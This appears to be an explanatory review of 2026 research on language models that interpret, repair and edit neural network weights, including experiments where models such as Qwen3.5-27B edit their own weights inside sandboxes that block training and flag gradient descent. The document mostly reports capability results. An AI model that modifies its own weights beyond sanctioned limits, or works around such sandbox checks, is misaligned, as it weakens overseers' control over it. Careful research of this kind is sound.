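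Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, tested factual knowledge by asking three language models to write networks that answer four-option science questions. Each writer saw only ten labelled examples. When free to choose a design, all three built tables of facts with a fixed lookup procedure, and the best of these reached 54.4% after several rounds of revision. The small Transformers they wrote scored about 36% at most. Small networks trained from scratch on 3,358 questions scored no higher than 33%, below the best written networks of either kind. But Qwen3.5-0.8B, which had already been trained on a large amount of text, reached 82.1% after fine-tuning on the same questions. The tables also depended indirectly on training, because their facts came from language models that had learned them in training.

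### What Astra could read in trained weights

Each unit in Astra's Breakout network has a clear function, which makes the network easy to translate back into code. Trained networks are harder to read, but when Takehi and colleagues showed Astra the weights of four networks trained to play Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway, it named every game correctly without tools. Goworek and colleagues repeated the test three times and got the same result. When they shuffled the weights, Astra did no better than chance, so it had been using information in the original weights.

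Most of that information was easy to see in the weights. Every weight in the first layer belongs to a known square of the game board, and the prompt labelled the types of object, such as the agent, moving objects and rewards. Goedecke turned the first layer into heatmaps with three lines of Python. In the Breakout heatmap, the paddle appears as a line along the bottom. The task also doesn't require the strongest models. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got correct answers for three of the games from a model small enough to run on a laptop. But Goworek and colleagues found that this model was right just under 40% of the time over 132 runs.

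They then trained networks on games of their own to see whether Astra could read more than the layout. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it thought the player collected a mole by stepping on it. In another, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that fires at it. Astra correctly described a descent past moving hazards to a target on the bottom row, but it missed that the ship was firing the hazards and called the game Frogger. It worked out an unusual control only once, in a shooting game, where it reasoned that "up" and "down" must fire shots because the player never left the middle row.

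In language models, Astra did better at finding known mechanisms than at judging behaviour. Takehi and colleagues gave it three small models that predict text one character at a time. Astra used Python to identify the attention heads that copy earlier text, and its list matched the measured heads exactly in all three. Human researchers had already published the method it used, which again fits Nanda's description. Astra failed all four times when it had to tell from weights alone which of two models was sycophantic, meaning too quick to flatter users or agree with them. Once it could see the models' attention patterns on texts it had picked, it chose correctly in three out of three pairs. Maier notes that guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

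A test of Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that descriptions of trained networks can go wrong when the model writing them fills in meaning from datasets it remembers. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude small image classifiers as plain text. Claude's arithmetic was often accurate. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of vehicle and animal pictures, it named the dataset and correctly found that the outputs fall into two groups. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the groups, but it labelled the classes as if they were in their usual order and misidentified every pair it interpreted. It also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food.

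### WeightBench

Most of these results come from a few runs on tasks the researchers chose themselves. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests these skills more systematically, with 42 tasks on networks ranging from 2,000 weights to 7 billion. The agents work in a sealed environment that limits forward passes and flags attempts to use gradient descent. The benchmark also rearranges the weights without changing what the network computes, so that an agent can't rely on remembering where a known fault lies.

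Each task has a score from 0 to 1:

score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit size) × (1 − 0.1 × computation used)

For repairs, the gain is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, and the damage is the drop in performance on other tests. Edit size and computation are measured relative to their limits. For example, an edit that achieves 60% of the possible improvement but lowers performance on other tests by 10 percentage points scores about 0.48 before the penalties for edit size and computation, and about 0.39 if both penalties are at their maximum.

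| Skill (number of tasks) | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights (10) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Fixing networks (13) | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Writing from nothing (6) | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Recognising impossible edits (5) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compressing without data (8) | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

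Marasini and colleagues did not run GPT-6.1 Sol on four tasks about reasoning loops because of the cost, so its score for fixing leaves them out. These tasks resemble the Qwen repair and were difficult for the Claude models. Opus scored above zero on three, Sonnet on one and Haiku on none. No agent's repairs of language models came close to the best that gradient descent produced.

The scores probably understate what the models can do. Any run that the benchmark's monitoring flags scores zero until a person reviews it, and no one had reviewed the flagged runs, which included 11 of Opus's 77 runs. For half of the tasks, the designers' solution needed access that the agents did not have, so some of those tasks may be impossible under the rules.

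The tasks on impossible edits test whether an agent can tell a blocked ability from a missing one. The agent should refuse an edit that would require knowledge the network never learned, but not one that is difficult but possible. All three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500, about the same as random guessing. However, there were only five tasks, and Marasini and colleagues did not test Astra. In the MIT experiments, Astra could run Qwen and see its answers trail off into repetition, which is much stronger evidence of a blocked ability than the weights alone seem to provide.

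## Language models that edit their own weights

GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, stopped the loops of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. On November 19, 2026, Fan and colleagues published experiments in which Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, looked for the cause of its own failures in mathematics and tried to fix it by changing its own weights.

### What the model may do

Each session starts with a diagnosis based on the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. The model can then run Python code up to 200 times to read its weight matrices and save edited versions. It can also use up to 20 forward passes, each either to answer a batch of practice problems or to get the hidden states for texts it chooses. One of the functions provided performs direction removal.

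Training is not allowed. The Python session turns gradients off and blocks code that runs an optimiser, loads a model or uses the internet. It also blocks edits to the output layer and to the table that turns tokens into vectors. The instructions forbid edits that simply make the model stop thinking early regardless of the problem.

During a session, the model reasons with its original weights, and its edits take effect only in the forward passes it requests, so a bad edit can't impair its reasoning.

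The model judges an edit with a paired test, in which it answers the same problems with the original and edited weights, using the same random seeds. In one test, with three answers to each of 39 problems, the edit turned 14 wrong answers right and 4 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 10 answers out of 117, or 8.5 percentage points. In the main series of sessions, the researchers also held back some practice problems, tested the finished edit on 256 of them and let the model decide whether to submit or withdraw it.

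### Eight sessions and three edits

The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. In three of these, every edit it tried had failed the model's own tests, and in the other two the final check showed almost no gain. Fan and colleagues tested the three submitted edits on 490 held-out problems with eight answers each. The unedited model scored 57.2%.

| Session | Edit | Accuracy | Gain in points (95% interval) |
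|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 linear-attention layers | 57.8% | 0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | One direction subtracted five times over in layer 63 | 61.3% | 4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | 63.8% | 6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

Three quarters of this model's layers use linear attention, which keeps a running memory of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token. The time-step bias helps set how fast that memory fades. The model's explanation for the best edit was that faster fading would stop its long reasoning from getting stuck.

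After that edit, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, while accuracy among the answers that finished stayed at about 86%. The edit from session 2 showed the same pattern. The gains therefore came from the model finishing more often, as one would expect if the edits unblocked an ability it already had.

The gains may also depend on the token limit. The held-out tests allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, and Fan and colleagues report no tests with a longer limit. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop, so most of the answers that reached the limit were not looping, and some would probably have finished with more tokens. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) reports a gain that disappeared with a longer limit. An edit that made a DeepSeek model more likely to stop thinking raised its score on school word problems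 from 25.7% to 87.9% when answers could use about 1,000 tokens. With about 8,000 tokens, the original model scored 91.5% and the edited one 88.9%. That edit acted directly on the signal to stop, which Fan's rules forbid, so the gains from the 27B model's edits might shrink less with a longer limit.

The gains did not compound across the eight sessions, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. The sessions differed only in their random seed. Yet Fan and colleagues also present them as a steady improvement, in which the accuracy of the model in use "only rises". Accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 57.8% if the same three edits had come in reverse order.

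### Repairing a damaged copy

In the repair experiment, a copy of the model had a fault that was known to exist: very strong noise in eight rows of an MLP matrix in layer 30. The damaged copy solved none of 200 held-out problems. The undamaged model did the reasoning, knowing only that some of the copy's values were corrupt.

The model first looked for the damage in the earliest layers, but its edits there failed. It then compared the largest weight in each matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no higher than 162.3 in any other matrix it checked. The model capped every weight in the damaged matrix at 15 times the median, and did the same in 19 healthy matrices.

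The repaired copy scored 33.0%, against 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the faulty matrix, the score was 55.0%, so the other 19 changes lowered it by 22 percentage points. The repair also carried over to image questions, which the model had not used in the session. On six image benchmarks, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

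The model's repair reduced the noise but did not recover the lost weights, since the capped values bore no relation to the original ones. The fault was also easy to spot, because noise strong enough to break the model left outliers detectable with a simple ratio. Noise a tenth as strong had barely affected accuracy in a preliminary test.

### Smaller models, and a stricter framework

Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. About 90% of the 2B model's code failed, and its output described it as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model tried changes such as random noise. The edited version solved nothing in any of its 17 paired tests, but the model kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model tested its edits on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any harm. It then submitted an edit that cut its held-out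 accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues conclude that self-rewriting emerges with scale, but the evidence is thin because each smaller model had only one full session per task. In *Self-WSP*, from the same month, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) got Qwen3.5-0.8B to improve itself by giving it much less freedom. Their framework shows the model a list of its weight tensors, forces its proposed edits into a valid format and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on practice problems. After each kept edit, the edited model proposes the next one.

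In the best runs, accuracy rose from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K, the school word problems, and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. Typical runs gained less. The runs the researchers had picked in advance for testing improved by an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 points on MATH-500.

The 0.8B model showed little understanding of its edits. When the framework listed the tensors in order, 62% of the model's valid edits were to the first layer, compared with only 2.9% when the list was shuffled. The model's explanation for one successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", which it had copied from an answer to a word problem.

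These results are consistent with each other if the smaller models in Fan's sessions mainly lacked the ability to run a sensible experiment. Fan and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that scale adds "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself". In Ling's setup, the framework ran the experiment and the model only had to supply guesses.

### When the edited model writes the next edit

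Zhang and Li tested whether gains could compound in a larger model. Their system, SelfWrite, starts with Qwen3.8-27B and merges each accepted edit into the weights, so the edited model writes the next edit.

In each round, the current model answers 500 new problems four times and can read all its answers. In each of eight separate sessions, the model then writes a program that builds an edit. The edit can change each matrix by at most a tenth of its overall size, and each change must be a sum of at most 64 rank-one edits. SelfWrite scores the eight candidates on 500 hidden problems, called the gate, and merges the best one if it scores higher than the current model.

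The gate score rose from 73.95% to 76.45% over the first four rounds, with gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points, and did not rise in the fifth. Part of this rise is probably luck, because picking the best of eight noisy scores favours edits that scored well by chance. If all eight edits were useless and their noise was independent, the best would still appear to raise the score by about 1.4 standard deviations of the noise on average.

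The held-out problems are a fairer test. Accuracy on them rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more right answers out of 2,000. Zhang and Li give no interval for this gain. As a rough guide, Fan's intervals extended about 1.5 points either side even with nearly twice as many answers, so this 1.45-point gain could easily be noise.

Even if the gain is real, the experiment doesn't show where it came from. Zhang and Li did not put random or rule-based edits through the same selection. In the prompt, they also suggested direction removal to the model. They did not test whether the edited models were better at editing than the original. Ling and colleagues did, with their 0.8B model, and found that an editor that kept its original weights throughout did about as well on average.

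### How much the model's reasoning contributes

With the right selection, random edits can do about as well as a model's own edits on some problems. Ling and colleagues replaced the model that proposed edits with a random sampler and kept the rest of their framework. With the tensor list shuffled, the best random run reached 32.8% on GSM8K and the best self-edited run reached 31.9%. On MATH-500, random search found no improvement with the same number of attempts, while self-editing reached 17.3%. So the model's proposals had some value beyond chance, at least on the harder problems.

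Yao replaces the language model with fixed rules. The pipeline measures a network's weights and hidden states, then uses preset thresholds to choose among four repairs: capping outlying weights, removing a direction, correcting for a shift in the inputs, or refitting the last layer by a form of linear regression. It keeps a repair only if the repair helps on validation problems without damaging other abilities.

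In one comparison, Yao damaged a vision model called DINOv2-Base in six ways, with three trials of each. The rules chose the right repair in 15 of the 18 trials (83.3%), failing only in the three with a planted backdoor. Qwen3.8-27B, which had the same measurements and the same four repairs available as ready-made tools, chose correctly in 6 (33.3%). It recognised outlying weights reliably but missed shifted inputs, pruned weights and the second step of a double fault.

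This comparison gives the rules an advantage, because most of the faults were the kinds that the four repairs were designed to fix. Yao acknowledges that frontier models may still help with open-ended problems. The result is still relevant to Fan's repair experiment, because the ratio that exposed the damaged matrix is one of the first things Yao's pipeline measures, and capping the outliers is its first repair. The 27B model did work this out unaided, but a short script can apply the method once someone knows it.

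The rules can also adjust the time-step bias. As part of its fix for Qwen3.5-0.8B, Yao's pipeline lowered the bias by 0.3, while Fan's best edit to the 27B model raised it by 0.5. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models differ in size. They suggest that there is more than one way to disrupt endless reasoning, which would help to explain why random edits sometimes work.

### What an edit to one layer cannot add

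Yao also proves a limit on edits to a single linear layer when all the weights before it stay fixed. Suppose the editor has N example inputs. The features that reach the layer form a table Φ, with one row per input and one column per feature. Whatever weights the editor writes, the layer can only output weighted sums of those columns, plus a constant. If Y is the desired output, the smallest possible squared error is

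min ‖Φ(W + ΔW)ᵀ + 1(b + Δb)ᵀ − Y‖² = ‖(I − Π)Y‖²

The minimum is over all changes ΔW to the weights and Δb to the constants, and 1 is a column of ones. Π projects Y onto the set of all weighted sums of the columns. The remaining error is the part of Y that these sums cannot produce. Yao calls this the frozen-span bound.

For example, let two features x₁ and x₂ each be 1 or −1, and suppose the layer should output their product:

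| x₁ | x₂ | Constant | Desired output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is at right angles to each of the other three, so no weighted sum of them is closer to it than zero is. The layer therefore does best by outputting 0 every time, which gives a total squared error of 4. If an earlier layer had already computed the product, the edit would be trivial.

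Yao tested a similar task with images, where the answer depended on combining three separate patches. ResNet-18 processes patches locally and then adds up the results. It stayed at chance when Yao refitted only its last layer, but reached 100% accuracy when the whole network was trained. In a vision transformer, attention had already combined information from the patches, and refitting the last layer was enough to reach 100%.

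Edits across several layers can escape the bound because they change the features. In a network that computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is a nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, editing W₂ only changes how the existing features σ(W₁x) are combined, so creating new features requires editing W₁. In the example above, an editor could write an earlier layer with two units that use this σ and whose sum is |x₁ + x₂|. Subtracting 1 then gives the product.

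The bound also applies only to the edited layer's output. If that layer is in the middle of a network, later nonlinear layers may still compute something new from the change. Fan's best edit altered 48 layers, so the bound does not rule out that it added an ability. The evidence against an added ability is that the accuracy of the finished answers did not change.

The harder problem is finding a useful change among billions of weights. Random search becomes less efficient as the number of weights grows, whereas gradient descent calculates how to change each weight. Yao tried to teach Qwen3-8B about 16 new entities and then asked reworded questions about them. Editing the output layer and a random-search method both gave 0% correct answers. LoRA, which uses gradient descent to train small additions to the weight matrices, reached 43.8%.

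### Self-improvement through training

A model can also improve itself by choosing what to train on. In SEAL, a 2025 system by Adam Zweiger and colleagues, a language model writes its own training data and settings, called self-edits. Fan and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning first trains the model to write useful data, and gradient descent then uses the self-edits to change the weights. The gains don't accumulate in SEAL either, because, as Zhang and Li note, it discards the adapted weights after each episode.

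Agents can take over more of the process. PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether language-model agents can automate post-training, the stage that turns a newly trained language model into a useful assistant. Like the AI in Anthropic's scenario, these agents don't need to read weights.

Qwen3.5-0.8B allows a fairly direct comparison between training and self-editing. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) had the model solve practice problems with its thinking mode off, then used its correct answers to train 1,398 of its weights. With thinking on and a limit of 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 15.4% to 42.9%. Training on fifty examples for two minutes worked nearly as well.

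With 32,768 tokens, Syed's trained edit reached 45.7% accuracy. Astra's edit reached 52.1%, but the best result Ling and colleagues got from the model editing itself was 32.2%. When Syed added a larger trained edit at half strength to Astra's, accuracy rose to 62.2%.

Syed's training still mostly unblocked abilities the model already had. The original model already scored 41.0% with thinking off, and Syed concludes that the trained edits added little reasoning ability. This is unsurprising, since the training data consisted of problems the model could already solve. In the LoRA run on Yao's 16 entities, the examples contained facts the model didn't know, and gradient descent did add something new.
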